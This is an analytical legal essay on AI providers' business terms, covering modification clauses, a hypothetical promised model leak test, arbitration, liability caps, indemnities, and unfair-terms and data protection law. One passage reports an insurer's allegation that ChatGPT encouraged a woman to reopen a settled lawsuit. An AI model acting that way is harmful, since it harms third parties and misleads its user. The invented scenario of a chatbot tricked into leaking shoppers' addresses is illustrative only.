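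Developers can avoid some of this by choosing a dated version of a model, which the provider promises not to change, instead of a general name that always points to the newest version. But providers retire old models to free computing capacity. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but it does not list that page among the documents that make up its contract. When a provider retires a model, developers must move to a newer one, and their own checks on the old one lose most of their value.

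### How often terms change

Google is unusually open about its revisions. Its *Additional Terms of Service archive* (2025) lists 15 earlier versions of the Gemini API terms, dated from May 10, 2023 to October 17, 2025. That averages about one new version every nine weeks, but Google issued none for seven months in 2024 and three within 22 days in the autumn of 2025.

OpenAI rewrites its main agreement less often. Its *Business terms* (2023) date from August 28 of that year, and another version followed on November 14. *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a notice on its developer forum, announced a replacement effective May 31, 2025, and the next followed on January 1, 2026. OpenAI also makes smaller edits between versions. ConductAtlas (2026) logged one in May that only added a note that a link opens in a new window. The agreement that ConductAtlas captured in August, after the June edits,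 still carried the January date, so a customer who relies on the date at the top of the page will not learn of such changes.

A count of versions does not show whether the terms got worse. In *Set in Stone?* (2013), Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor tracked 264 consumer software licences from 2003 to 2010. They found that 39% changed at least one term materially, and that the average licence became longer and more favourable to the seller. No comparable study seems to exist for AI providers' business terms. The copyright indemnities of 2023 show that changes sometimes favour customers.

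Of the 86 generative AI products that Newman and Sawicki studied, 83 (96.5%) had terms that one side could change without the other's consent, and 76 of those expressly gave the provider that power. In 47, the provider could make changes without meaningful notice. Vidnoz, for example, reserves the right to update its terms "without prior notice", and others promise only to change the "last revised" date on the page. Anthropic's 30 days' notice looks generous by comparison, although most of the sample is consumer products.

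Change-of-terms clauses are also common outside the AI industry. Becher and Benoliel (2021), in *Sneak in Contracts*, examined the sign-in-wrap contracts of 500 of the most popular American websites and concluded that the vast majority let firms change customers' rights covertly. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, 479 of the 500 contracts (95.8%) had a change-of-terms clause.

*Hidden Contracts* (Becher and Benoliel, 2023) found that leading online firms also routinely change their consumer contracts and take the old versions off the public web, although those versions still bind customers. This practice would undercut a clause like Anthropic's, under which changes are not retroactive. If the provider broke its promise in February and deleted it in March, the owner must be able to show what the February text was. She should save a copy whenever she accepts new terms, even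 if the provider keeps an archive.

### What courts do about one-sided changes

Under a long-standing rule of American contract law, a promise that one side can drop at will is "illusory" because it does not bind that side to do anything. If all of one side's promises are illusory, there is no contract.

The Fourth Circuit's *Johnson v. Continental Finance Company* (2025) applied this rule to a credit card agreement. Two customers accused the lender of charging illegally high interest, and the lender tried to send their cases to arbitration. The agreement let it change any term "in our sole discretion", with whatever notice the law required. The court held that under Maryland law this made the agreement to arbitrate illusory. The trial judge had reasoned that the mention of notice made no difference, because the lender could change the terms first and tell customers afterwards.

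The judges also refused to leave the question to an arbitrator, since an arbitrator has authority only if a contract exists. For the same reason, they did not apply the clauses specifying Utah and Missouri law. In a case involving a chatbot firm in Baltimore, a court might therefore apply Maryland law to this question, even though the provider's terms specify California law.

The Fourth Circuit ruled the same way that day in *Bailey v Mercury Fin* (2025) and followed *Johnson* again in an unpublished decision in May. Judge Niemeyer dissented in both March cases on whether the clause made the agreement illusory. The court limited its ruling to Maryland law and said that other states could adopt or reject the approach (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Fourth Circuit Finds Unilateral Change in Terms Provision Rendered the Arbitration Agreement*, 2025). Even so, Ward saw a risk for websites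 whose terms change without notice and treat continued use as acceptance (*Amending Arbitration Clauses*, 2025).

Most American courts enforce modification clauses, according to Newman and Sawicki, especially if the party that can make changes has to give some notice. In *Cheek v. United Healthcare* (2003), Maryland's highest court refused to enforce an arbitration policy that the employer could change at any time without notice. Three years later, in *Holloman v. Circuit City*, it enforced one that the employer could change only once a year, with 30 days' notice. By that standard, Anthropic's clause would probably be enforceable even in Maryland. The part of OpenAI's clause that lets minor updates take effect on posting is more open to challenge.

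The same company can also get different results in different states. In 1998 a California appeals court enforced an arbitration clause in the employee handbook of the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness, although the company could rewrite the handbook. The judges reasoned that California law required the company to use that power fairly and in good faith. In 2012 a federal appeals court applying Texas law held that the chain's arbitration clause was illusory, because the company could change it retroactively.

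Courts disagree about who should decide such cases, too. The Tenth Circuit ruled in 2016 that an arbitrator must decide whether a whole agreement is illusory. The Fourth Circuit itself sent a somewhat similar dispute with Amazon to arbitration in 2023. In *Johnson*, it explained that the Amazon plaintiff had really been complaining about unfairness, not denying that a contract existed.

These cases mostly involve customers or employees who want to escape a contract, whereas the chatbot firm wants to hold the provider to one. If a court ruled that the provider's promises were illusory and no contract had formed, the firm would lose the leak test along with the rest of the contract. *Johnson* would help the firm get into court for some other claim, but it would not make the promise enforceable.

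Good faith is a more useful argument, since California law governs both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for customers outside Europe. *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) shows its limits. Pacific Bell had told its managers that it would find them other work if their jobs disappeared, as long as its business plan did not change materially. It later dropped the policy without showing any such change. The California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a promise of indefinite length after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, if it does not interfere with benefits employees have already earned.

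If arbitrators treated a testing promise the same way, a provider could delete it with 30 days' notice for ordinary business reasons. The owner would have a stronger case if the provider deleted the promise, called the change immaterial, and released an untested model the next day.

She might also argue that she never received notice. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit refused to bind a telephone customer to new terms that his provider had merely posted online, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. This argument is of limited help to the chatbot firm because the firm agreed that posting counts as notice. Even if the firm won, it would show only that the old promise lasted somewhat longer.

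### Why providers need some of this power

Providers have good reasons to want to change terms quickly. If criminals found a new way to use a model for fraud, a provider that needed every customer's consent could not ban it, and the criminals would be the least likely to agree. Even honest customers would take months to answer.

The "Covered Models" clause in Anthropic's service-specific terms lets the company keep and review customers' data even where it had agreed to store none (zero data retention). Anthropic can add models to the clause without editing the contract.

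The clause also applies to customers who use a covered model through a cloud company. Anthropic otherwise has no access to what customers send through its technology on Amazon's and Google's platforms. A small firm that chose a cloud platform for privacy would lose some of that privacy by using a covered model, although Anthropic must still handle the data under its data processing agreement.

There is a real safety argument for this clause. Someone planning a cyberattack can divide the work into dozens of questions that look harmless one at a time, and a reviewer can see the pattern only if the provider has kept them. If customers could insist on zero retention, the people most worth reviewing could use it to avoid review. But the clause overrides a promise that a hospital or law firm may have relied on when it chose Anthropic, and it does so in data protection, where providers otherwise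 make their firmest commitments.

The need for speed justifies letting a provider add restrictions on use, or monitor for abuse, without waiting for consent. It does little to justify letting a provider drop its own duty to test, since ending the leak test after 30 days rather than 12 months makes nobody safer. In a real emergency, Anthropic can already suspend access without changing the contract. Tests can go out of date, and a fixed promise could force a provider to keep running a useless one. That is a fair reason to let it replace a test, but not to let it drop the duty to test.

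### How a promise could last

The most obvious remedy is to copy OpenAI's rule for its output indemnity, which OpenAI may not materially reduce without the customer's written consent. The modification clause lets OpenAI alone judge what is material, but this rule does not, so an arbitrator could decide. A similar rule for testing might let the provider replace the leak test with one at least as demanding, but not weaken or drop it.

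Such a sentence needs careful drafting. The modification clause covers the whole agreement, so a provider could try to delete the promise not to weaken the test and then weaken it. An arbitrator would probably reject that, because the promise would then mean nothing, but stating that the modification clause does not apply to the sentence would remove the doubt. New products are a harder problem. OpenAI's November 2026 service terms exclude Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices, from the output indemnity. The exclusion takes nothing away from a customer whose agreement is older than the tool. A testing promise protected in the same way could cover only the models on sale when the customer signed up, unless it expressly extended to future models.

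Fixed model versions help with a different risk, that the model changes after the firm has tested it. If the provider guaranteed that a dated version would stay available and unchanged for, say, 18 months, the firm could run its own checks once and rely on them for that long. It would still depend on the provider for the tests it cannot run itself. A frozen model also keeps its weaknesses. If someone found a new way to extract shoppers' addresses, the firm would want the provider to fix the model, so the guarantee would need an exception for security fixes, with notice of what had changed.

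A right to leave with a refund also has a precedent. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* gives customers 30 days to object when OpenAI brings in a new sub-processor, an outside company that handles customers' data. If the two sides cannot resolve the objection within another 30 days, either may end the affected services, and OpenAI refunds fees paid in advance. The same procedure could apply when a provider weakens a safety promise.

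A refund would be worth little to small deployers, though. Suppose each of the invented provider's 10,000 small customers held $300 in credit. If the 0.2% who read the terms noticed the deletion and left, the provider would refund $6,000. The refund would matter more to a company that had paid $1 million in advance, but that company probably already has a signed order form.

Longer notice would help the ten-person firm more than a refund, because most of its loss is the $2,400 of work to switch models. Anthropic already delays material changes for public schools until their next order or renewal. A provider could do something similar for online customers by emailing them 12 months before any testing promise ended. The provider would have to keep running the test for a year after it wanted to stop, which is a modest cost if it was going to test its models anyway. The owner could wait to switch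 until she next rebuilt the chatbot, when choosing a different model would cost her almost nothing extra.

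## Whether a breach would be found, proved and paid for

Suppose the provider's standard terms still include the leak test. On March 1 the provider, racing a competitor, releases a new model without running the test, and the chatbot firm switches to it. The firm's software passes the shops' order records to the model so the chatbot can answer questions about deliveries. In late August a stranger tricks the chatbot into listing shoppers' names and home addresses. The firm's biggest client leaves, other shops demand compensation, and the firm loses $250,000 in all.

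### Noticing that the provider skipped the test

The leak shows the owner that someone could trick the model, but it doesn't show that the provider skipped the test, because tests miss things. Suppose providers skip the test for 2% of releases, and that a serious leak hits 5% of firms using a tested model and 15% of firms using an untested one. Leaks then occur in 5.2% of all cases, and 0.3% of all cases involve both a leak and a skipped test, so a firm that suffers a leak should put the chance of a skipped test at about 6%. A firm that suffers no leak has even less reason to suspect that the provider skipped the test.

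She could try to trick the model herself, but OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to bypass its safety mitigations, and its ban on reverse engineering extends to "model extraction or stealing attacks". A consultant who spent a week coaxing personal data out of the model would arguably break both rules. OpenAI could then suspend the account, and the firm would lose its own protection against claims for indirect losses. Even if the test succeeded, it would show only how the model behaves, not what the provider did before releasing it.

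The audit reports that OpenAI offers customers contain an independent auditor's assessment of the design and effectiveness of its security policies, procedures and controls. They are useful to a firm worried about who can get into OpenAI's systems, but the agreement does not extend the audits to how the company tests its models. The reports are also confidential, so the firm could not pass one on to a shop that asked for it. Anthropic's main terms offer no audit report. An auditor could easily also check whether a dated record of the leak test exists for each release, and a contract that required this check would solve much of the detection problem.

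Without such a check, the truth would probably come out through a whistleblower or a journalist, perhaps years later. California generally allows four years to sue over a written contract, and neither company's terms shorten that. Of the 86 products that Newman and Sawicki studied, ten have terms that set a shorter limit. Eight of those allow one year, the same period that defeated Diedrich's claim in the TaxWise case.

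### Proving the breach and the cause

The proof is in the provider's files, and the firm has no right to see them before a dispute. Arbitration would help, because under the JAMS rules that Anthropic uses, the two sides exchange relevant documents and can normally each question one witness under oath before the hearing. But the firm's owner must pay to start arbitration before she knows whether the evidence supports her claim. Under OpenAI's terms, a party that brings a frivolous claim must also reimburse the other side's fees. A claim based on a leak and a suspicion is probably not frivolous, but the rule would make a cautious owner hesitate.

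If the files showed that an engineer had tried fifty prompts one afternoon, the parties would argue about whether that counted as the leak test. A similar dispute arose over Anthropic's subscriptions, when a customer complained that two plans advertised as "5x" and "20x" delivered far less usage than that (The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*). Anthropic replied that it had made no such commitment, as the title of Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* indicates. A judge later narrowed the case but let it go ahead, finding the advertising "plausibly misleading" (Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). "Test for leaks" is even less precise than "20x", so its meaning would also be open to argument unless the contract named the test and the number of attempts.

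Causation is harder still to prove. The firm must show that the test would have found this weakness and that the provider would have fixed it by August. If the test catches 60% of such weaknesses and the provider fixes 80% of those in time, testing would have had a 48% chance of preventing the leak. That is just short of "more likely than not", so the firm could lose even after proving the breach beyond doubt. The provider would also fairly object that the firm sent the model every shopper's record when it needed only one. California's Civil Code rules out contract damages that are not "clearly ascertainable in both their nature and origin".

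A contract could avoid disputes about what caused a loss by fixing a sum that the provider owes each customer whenever it skips the test, even if nothing goes wrong.

### Where the firm must bring its claim

Neither provider lets the firm go straight to court. OpenAI's customers must first fill in a form and try to settle. If they haven't settled after 60 days, either side may start arbitration with National Arbitration and Mediation, a private company. One arbitrator decides the case by telephone, by video, on paper or in person in San Francisco. The party that starts the case pays all the filing fees, and the arbitration company's rules divide the other costs. The 2026 agreement still sends all disputes to arbitration, even those older than the agreement, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mandatory binding arbitration for all Disputes*.

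Anthropic's terms set a 45-day settlement period, followed by arbitration in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers, but do not specify who pays. Both companies also bar class actions, in which one claimant sues on behalf of everyone in the same position.

Newman and Sawicki found mandatory arbitration clauses in 47 of their 86 sets of terms (54.7%), class waivers in 44 (51.2%), and both in 41. A footnote in their draft gives slightly lower figures, 51% for arbitration and 47% for class waivers. Both sets of figures are below those in an earlier study of online terms in other industries, which found such clauses in about two thirds of contracts.

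OpenAI's May 2025 agreement exempts small-claims cases from arbitration, as do 31 of the 47 arbitration clauses. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception. Small-claims court could suit the firm, since a California company can claim up to $6,250 there for a filing fee of under $100, and the owner can represent it herself. But the provider doesn't have to hand over its records, so the procedure works better for a claim about a billing error than for one about a missing test.

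Anthropic's terms do leave both sides free to seek equitable relief, which includes a court order to do something or to stop. Their liability cap applies to damages, so it would not prevent an order to run the test. The English Court of Appeal accepted in *AB v CD* (2014) that a cap on damages can be a reason to grant an injunction, and Irish courts, which have jurisdiction over Anthropic's European customers, often consider English rulings. But the firm would have to learn about the missing test before the harm was done, and judges are reluctant to order technical work that they would have to supervise.

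### What is left of the $250,000

Providers limit damages with two clauses. One excludes whole kinds of loss, usually "indirect" or "consequential" losses, meaning those that follow from the customer's own dealings with others. The other caps damages for whatever remains. Newman and Sawicki found exclusions in 83 of the 86 sets of terms (96.5%) and a cap in 72 (83.7%). The table applies Anthropic's exclusions to an invented breakdown of the firm's loss.

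| Loss | Amount | Under Anthropic's exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the client that left | $170,000 | Excluded as lost profits |
| Compensation to other shops | $50,000 | Probably excluded as consequential |
| Investigating the leak and notifying shoppers | $25,800 | Arguable |
| Moving to another model | $2,400 | Excluded as the cost of substitute services |
| Six months of fees for the untested model | $1,800 | Recoverable at most |

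If the arbitrator allows only the fees, the firm gets $1,800. If she also treats the investigation as a direct loss, the total rises to $27,600, but the cap of twelve months' fees cuts it to $3,600, or 1.4% of what the firm lost. A firm that had been a customer for only three months would have a cap of $900.

OpenAI's exclusions are less strict. They do not apply where OpenAI breaches its security commitments or its duty of confidentiality. If those commitments included a leak test and OpenAI breached that commitment, the firm could claim its lost profit. But the cap is a separate clause with fewer exceptions, and it would still limit the award to $3,600.

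Suppose the firm pays a $2,000 filing fee, $6,000 for its half of the arbitrator's time, and a lawyer for 60 hours at $400, for a total of $32,000. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, win or lose. With an even chance of winning the full $3,600, the firm would spend $32,000 to recover $1,800 on average. To break even at those odds, the claim would have to be worth $64,000, and a customer would need to spend about $5,300 a month to have a cap that high.

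One clause in OpenAI's agreement could change these sums. If at least 25 customers with the same or similar lawyers file much the same claim within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. Fifty firms that had each had a leak could together recover up to $180,000. If the joint case cost $75,000, each would pay $1,500 for an even chance of $3,600, and they would need to establish only once whether the test took place. Companies mainly use such clauses to avoid paying thousands of separate fees, but this one may also be a small deployer's best route, though somebody would still have to find the other firms.

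The cap also limits how much a breach costs the provider. The invented provider's testing programme cost $1 million a year, so about 278 customers would have to win the full $3,600 before skipping it became more expensive than running it. In an ordinary arbitration, each customer has to prove its whole case, even if another customer has already won.

### When the bill goes to the firm

The shoppers whose addresses leaked may sue the provider, which has more money than the firm. Suppose the case costs the provider $400,000 in settlement and legal fees. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the broad indemnity clause in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement could make the firm pay the whole $400,000 on top of its own $250,000. The firm could recover at most $3,600 from OpenAI.

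The indemnity clause makes no exception for claims that OpenAI helped to cause. California courts might read one in, because they are reluctant to apply a general indemnity to the protected party's own active negligence. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer does not have to indemnify Anthropic to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or violation of the law. A provider's promise to test would therefore help the firm resist an indemnity claim, even if a breach of that promise was hardly worth suing over. But the firm would still have to prove that the provider skipped the test.

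Newman and Sawicki found customer indemnities in 75 of the 86 sets of terms, and in 60 of those 75, using the service was enough to trigger the duty to indemnify. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, found a similar pattern in the terms of nine AI coding tools, whose providers consistently leave users responsible for correctness, safety and legal compliance. JetBrains, for example, asks users to indemnify it against claims about both inputs and outputs.

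A provider may well decide not to pursue a ten-person firm that cannot pay, particularly if the publicity would embarrass the provider. The firm's insurer is a more attractive target.

### The people who never signed

In the earlier example about leaks, nine tenths of the harm fell on shoppers, and the firm can claim for that harm only if it has to compensate them. Many legal systems let outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit, but OpenAI's agreement states that it has no intended third-party beneficiaries and gives third parties no right to sue.

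Anthropic's terms don't address this point, but a shopper's claim under them would probably fail too. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), a worker sued the payroll company her employer had hired, saying it had miscalculated her wages. The California Supreme Court ruled that she could not enforce the payroll contract because its purpose was to help the employer, not the staff. A contract for access to a model similarly exists to supply the deployer.

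The shopper could complain to the shop, the shop could claim from the chatbot firm, and the firm could claim from the provider. Each contract in that chain may have its own liability cap, so the company that skipped the test is likely to bear little of the loss.

Third parties who want to bring a claim directly against a provider must rely on law that applies without a contract. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports one such claim. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America accuses OpenAI of wrongfully interfering with a settlement, because ChatGPT allegedly encouraged a woman to reopen a case she had settled with the insurer.

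### Whether a court would strike out the clauses

American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable, or extremely unfair, clause. In California the customer must show both an unfair process and an unfair result, and strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. The chatbot firm can show an unfair process fairly easily, since it had to take the terms or leave them, but an unfair result is much harder for a business to show.

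Businesses sometimes succeed in challenging standard terms. In *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company had bought a tomato-processing machine that could not handle its crop. A California appeals court refused to enforce the manufacturer's warranty disclaimer and its exclusion of consequential damages, noting that standard terms can surprise business people as much as they surprise consumers.

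*Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a later California case, is closer to the leak test. A maker of disinfecting equipment complained that a laboratory had tested its product badly, but this time the court upheld the limit on liability. Newman and Sawicki likewise report that courts generally enforce exclusions of damages between businesses, though the law is less settled for online consumer terms. Providers can add that their caps, as written, protect both sides. But the customer's indemnity has no cap, which makes it the clause most exposed to a challenge.

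Class waivers are safer still for providers. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), small merchants accused the card company of breaking competition law. None of them could recover more than $38,549, and the expert evidence they needed would have cost several hundred thousand dollars. The US Supreme Court enforced the waiver anyway, holding that a right survives even if enforcing it is not worth the expense. The chatbot firm is in almost the same position. Under OpenAI's terms, it would probably have to make its fairness argument to the arbitrator, who decides all but a few issues.

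A claim for gross negligence has a better chance. OpenAI's agreement lifts the exclusions and the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so an email from a manager ordering staff to skip the promised test and hide the omission could make the whole $250,000 recoverable. At a cost of $32,000, the claim would then be worth bringing if its chance of success were above 13%.

Anthropic's terms make no such exception, but they apply the cap only as far as the law permits. In 2007, the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that covered gross negligence at a city's summer camp. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the court ruled that even contracts between businesses cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though they can limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. A provider that knowingly skipped the test might therefore keep its cap unless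 it also broke a duty that exists apart from the contract.

OpenAI has softened its terms for one customer, the federal government, by replacing arbitration with the government's usual disputes procedure and removing the liability cap for injury or death caused by negligence.

### Lawsuits by business customers

No court seems to have decided a safety claim by an API customer against OpenAI, Anthropic or Google under their business terms in 2025 or 2026. Arbitrations rarely leave a public record, so some claims may have gone unnoticed.

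The closest case followed a data breach at Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to its API website. The breach exposed limited data about some API users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Vendor Mixpanel Face Lawsuit After Data Breach*. On December 1, 2025, a Californian named Jon Woodard sued both companies, arguing among other things that they had broken an "implied contract" to protect users' information (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025)). The plaintiffs eventually included both businesses and consumers, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy. OpenAI asked the court to send them to individual arbitration, and they dropped the case before replying, so the judge never ruled on their claims. Their reasons are not public, but the sums above may explain the decision.

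In July 2026 the owner of a bridal design business sued OpenAI over advice from ChatGPT that she says left her with defective confidentiality agreements. She had a paid subscription and was not building on the API. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that she asked the chatbot to sign a contract promising to tell the truth, and that she wants OpenAI held to it. That claim is unlikely to succeed, since a chatbot has no obvious authority to sign for the company. The case shows that a customer may have to rely on a weak claim like this when the written terms contain no promise about accuracy.

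Legion, a legal technology company, lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 after a government directive. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but it sued the US government, not Anthropic, according to The Next Web (2026). A contract claim against Anthropic would have been weak, because the contract allows Anthropic to suspend customers when the law prohibits it from serving them, without owing anything for their losses.

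### Leaving and complaining instead of suing

Arguably, providers do not need lawsuits to keep them honest. If the press learned that a provider had skipped a test it had promised to thousands of businesses, large customers might leave. Anthropic depends heavily on a few such customers, and losing them would cost it far more than $3,600. A written promise would strengthen this threat even if no small firm ever sued, because a journalist could compare the promise with what the provider did.

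This is a good argument, and it probably explains much of the care providers already take. Customers do punish suppliers this way. After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel without waiting for a court. But OpenAI was a prominent customer that knew what had happened. If the chatbot firm left, the provider would lose only $300 a month.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids either side to make any public statement about their relationship or the agreement without written permission, so a business owner who posted that OpenAI had broken its promise to her firm would arguably be in breach herself. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act voids gag clauses in standard contracts imposed on individuals, but it may not protect a company. Anthropic's main terms contain no comparable ban.

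Bad publicity also tends to follow a leak that reaches the news, whether or not the provider ran the test. A provider that skips the test and happens to have no leak loses nothing.

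## Contract terms that the law requires

A legislature can improve a small deployer's contract without giving the deployer any bargaining power. It can strike out bad terms, such as the cap that would let the chatbot firm recover only $3,600 of its $250,000 loss, or insert good ones, such as a duty to report a leak. Most law on standard contracts strikes terms out, but data protection law inserts them, so it is the better guide to what a required term on model testing might achieve.

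### Laws that strike out unfair terms

Consumer law has voided unfair clauses for decades, and some countries now protect businesses too. None of the four laws in the table was written for AI models.

| Law | Whom it protects | What it voids | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Consumer Law | Businesses with fewer than 100 employees or a turnover below A$10 million | Standard terms that create a significant imbalance, cause detriment and go beyond what the other side reasonably needs | Fines of A$50 million or more for a company, depending on its gains and turnover |
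| EU Data Act, Article 13 | Any business on which another business imposes a term | Unfair terms on access to data, its use, or liability for data-related duties | The term does not bind; any fines are up to member states |
| UK Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 | Any business that deals on another's written standard terms | Unreasonable exclusions and limits of liability | None |
| German Civil Code, sections 305–310 | Any business that accepts another's standard terms | Terms that put it at an unreasonable disadvantage, contrary to good faith | None, though trade associations can seek injunctions |

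Australia's law is the toughest. From November 2016, courts could void unfair terms in small-business contracts but could not fine the companies that used them. In 2022, for example, the Federal Court declared 38 terms in Fujifilm's small-business contracts unfair, and the only consequence was that the company lost those terms. Since November 2023, it has been illegal even to propose an unfair term, and each term counts as a separate breach.

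The Australian statute's examples of terms that may be unfair include clauses that let only one side change the contract and clauses that limit the other side's right to sue. A provider can defend such a clause by proving that it reasonably needs the clause. This would be much easier for a clause that lets the provider add bans than for one that lets it drop its own testing duty.

The Data Act's rule has applied to new contracts since September 2025, and it treats a term as imposed on a business only if the business tried to negotiate it and could not influence the wording. An owner who just clicks "I agree" may therefore get no protection, but she may get it if she first emails the provider to object to the liability cap and receives a form reply. The provider must then prove that it did not impose the term. Article 13 bans clauses that exclude liability for gross negligence, and presumes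 that a clause is unfair if it "inappropriately" limits remedies. A $3,600 cap on liability for a $250,000 leak seems a good candidate for that presumption, if a promise to test for leaks counts as a data-related duty.

British and German judges have more practice with liability clauses. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software from a computer company led a council to set its local tax too low. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the company's £100,000 cap was unreasonable, partly because the company carried £50 million of insurance. German courts go further and delete an excessive clause entirely instead of reducing it to a lawful size. The ordinary rules of the Civil Code, which set no cap, then apply.

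A provider can often avoid both laws by choosing another country's law. The British Act generally does not apply if the contract chooses foreign law, unless the provider imposed that choice mainly to evade the Act. A Berlin firm whose contract with an Irish company specifies Irish law would probably lose the protection of the German rules too. Australian law is harder to avoid. In *Karpik v Carnival* (2023), the High Court applied it to a class action waiver in a cruise ticket bought in Canada under American law, because the cruise company did business in Australia, and held the waiver void. That case concerned a consumer, but the same section also protects small businesses.

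### What is left when a disclaimer goes

Striking out a disclaimer restores the legal default, which sometimes includes a real duty. Under English law, a contract for services includes an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill. Australian law gives a similar guarantee to almost any customer, business or not, whose purchase costs A$100,000 or less. The supplier cannot exclude this guarantee, but for business services it can usually limit the remedy to supplying the service again or paying for a replacement. Germany's highest civil court held in 2006 that a contract for software running on the supplier's machines is normally a lease, and a lessor must keep the leased item fit for its agreed use.

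A duty of care could cover the leak test indirectly. If every competent developer tests for leaks of personal data, an expert could testify that a developer who skipped the test was careless. The firm would still need to discover that the provider had skipped it, and the expert would need evidence that such testing is industry custom. The default rule doesn't specify a test, and it doesn't require the provider to report the results or tell the firm about a failure before a leak happens.

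In California, the default may give a firm like this one almost nothing. Its loss is purely financial, and the economic loss rule usually prevents a party to a contract from claiming negligence for that kind of loss. The state's Supreme Court applied the rule in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). Voiding the clause that bars negligence claims would then help an injured person far more than a firm that has lost a client.

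Providers could also rewrite disclaimers as product descriptions. Unfair-terms laws generally exempt the main subject of the contract, because judges do not want to decide what people should buy. If a court voided "we are not liable for leaks", a provider might instead sell "an experimental text generator that may reveal any data you send it". Customers might notice that description, which would be a gain, but the provider would be promising them less than before.

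### Voiding terms one at a time

Newman and Sawicki want legislatures to void one-sided terms and to punish companies that combine many of them. They reject better disclosure as a remedy because a clearer consent screen mainly makes harsh terms easier to enforce and may encourage more companies to adopt them. They also argue that voiding the terms is not enough on its own. California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses in employment contracts since 1872, yet employers kept including them, and workers who believed they were enforceable changed their behaviour. Australia's experience before 2023 supports the same conclusion.

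Their argument about accumulation is the strongest part of the proposal, and the chatbot firm's losses illustrate it. Pursuing the claim costs $32,000.

| What the law voids | Most the firm could recover |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,600 |
| Only the exclusion of lost profits and consequential losses | $3,600 |
| Only the liability cap | $27,600 |
| Both | $250,000 |

The claim is worth bringing only in the last row. Newman and Sawicki make this criticism of S. 2367, a Senate bill that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced in July 2025. The bill would create a federal claim for misuse of personal data and void arbitration clauses and class waivers for that claim, but it would leave damages caps in place. Newman and Sawicki expect states to act before Congress does, and suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could also ban particular terms.

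The proposal mostly concerns users, and a legislature that modeled it on consumer law might not cover ten-person firms. If liability caps were void, a provider facing uncapped claims from every $300-a-month customer would raise its prices or drop some customers. A cap of ten times annual fees, for example, with full liability for gross negligence, would be easier to insure. Most importantly, the proposal only removes contract terms, so even its strictest version would not require a provider to promise a test.

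### The contract that data protection law dictates

Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does oblige companies to make promises. It applies whenever one business (the controller) has another (the processor) handle personal data on its behalf. If a shop's customer asks the chatbot about a parcel, the shop is normally the controller, the chatbot firm its processor, and the model provider a sub-processor. The parties must have a contract, which may be electronic, and it must bind the processor to:

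- follow the controller's documented instructions and keep the data confidential
- take the security measures that the GDPR requires
- bring in other processors only with authorisation, and bind them to the same duties
- help the controller answer people's requests about their data and deal with breaches
- delete or return the data at the end
- supply evidence of compliance and allow audits

Both sides break the law if they don't have the contract, and fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. In 2022 the French regulator fined Dedalus Biologie, a supplier of laboratory software, €1.5 million after a leak of medical data on almost 500,000 people. It found, among other violations, that the company's standard terms lacked the clauses Article 28 requires.

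HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, works in much the same way. Before a clinic lets an outside company handle patient records, it must obtain a "business associate agreement", in which the company promises to maintain safeguards, report breaches, bind its subcontractors and open its own records to the federal health department. The rule applies to small buyers too. In 2017 a children's digestive health practice in Illinois paid $31,000 because it could not produce a signed agreement with a company that stored its records.

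These laws avoid the problem that defeated the informed-minority hypothesis, because buying without the clause is illegal even if the owner neither reads it nor values it. If a law forbade deployers to buy without a testing clause, about 560 small customers who obeyed it, at $1,800 of margin each, would be enough to make the invented provider's $1 million testing programme worth promising. These laws are also the closest thing to proof that regulation can "propagate back" up the chain, but they work because they spell out what the buyer must obtain.

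A provider also cannot easily remove a term that the law requires. If OpenAI dropped its promise to report data breaches, its European customers could no longer lawfully send it personal data such as shoppers' addresses.

### What a customer gets by clicking

The data processing addendum to OpenAI's business agreement places the same obligations on the company whether the customer is a bank or someone who clicks "I agree". The right-hand column of the table gives a possible equivalent for model safety, which no provider offers.

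| Subject | OpenAI's addendum | A possible safety equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Security | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures, set out in the agreement | A named test before each release |
| Bad news | Notice of a personal data breach "without undue delay" | Notice of a failed test within 15 days |
| New suppliers | Notice of each new sub-processor and 30 days to object | Notice of each new model version and time to object |
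| Proof | Compliance documents once a year, and an audit at the customer's expense | An independent summary of the test records |
| Help | Reasonable help with privacy assessments | Help with the deployer's own safety checks |

Some of these duties are narrower than they first appear. OpenAI may announce a new sub-processor in a blog post, and it emails only customers who subscribe to its mailing list. Audits are available only "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws", so a Texas firm that no such law covers may have no right to one. Where the law allows, OpenAI can offer a summary of its audit reports instead, which is all a ten-person firm could afford.

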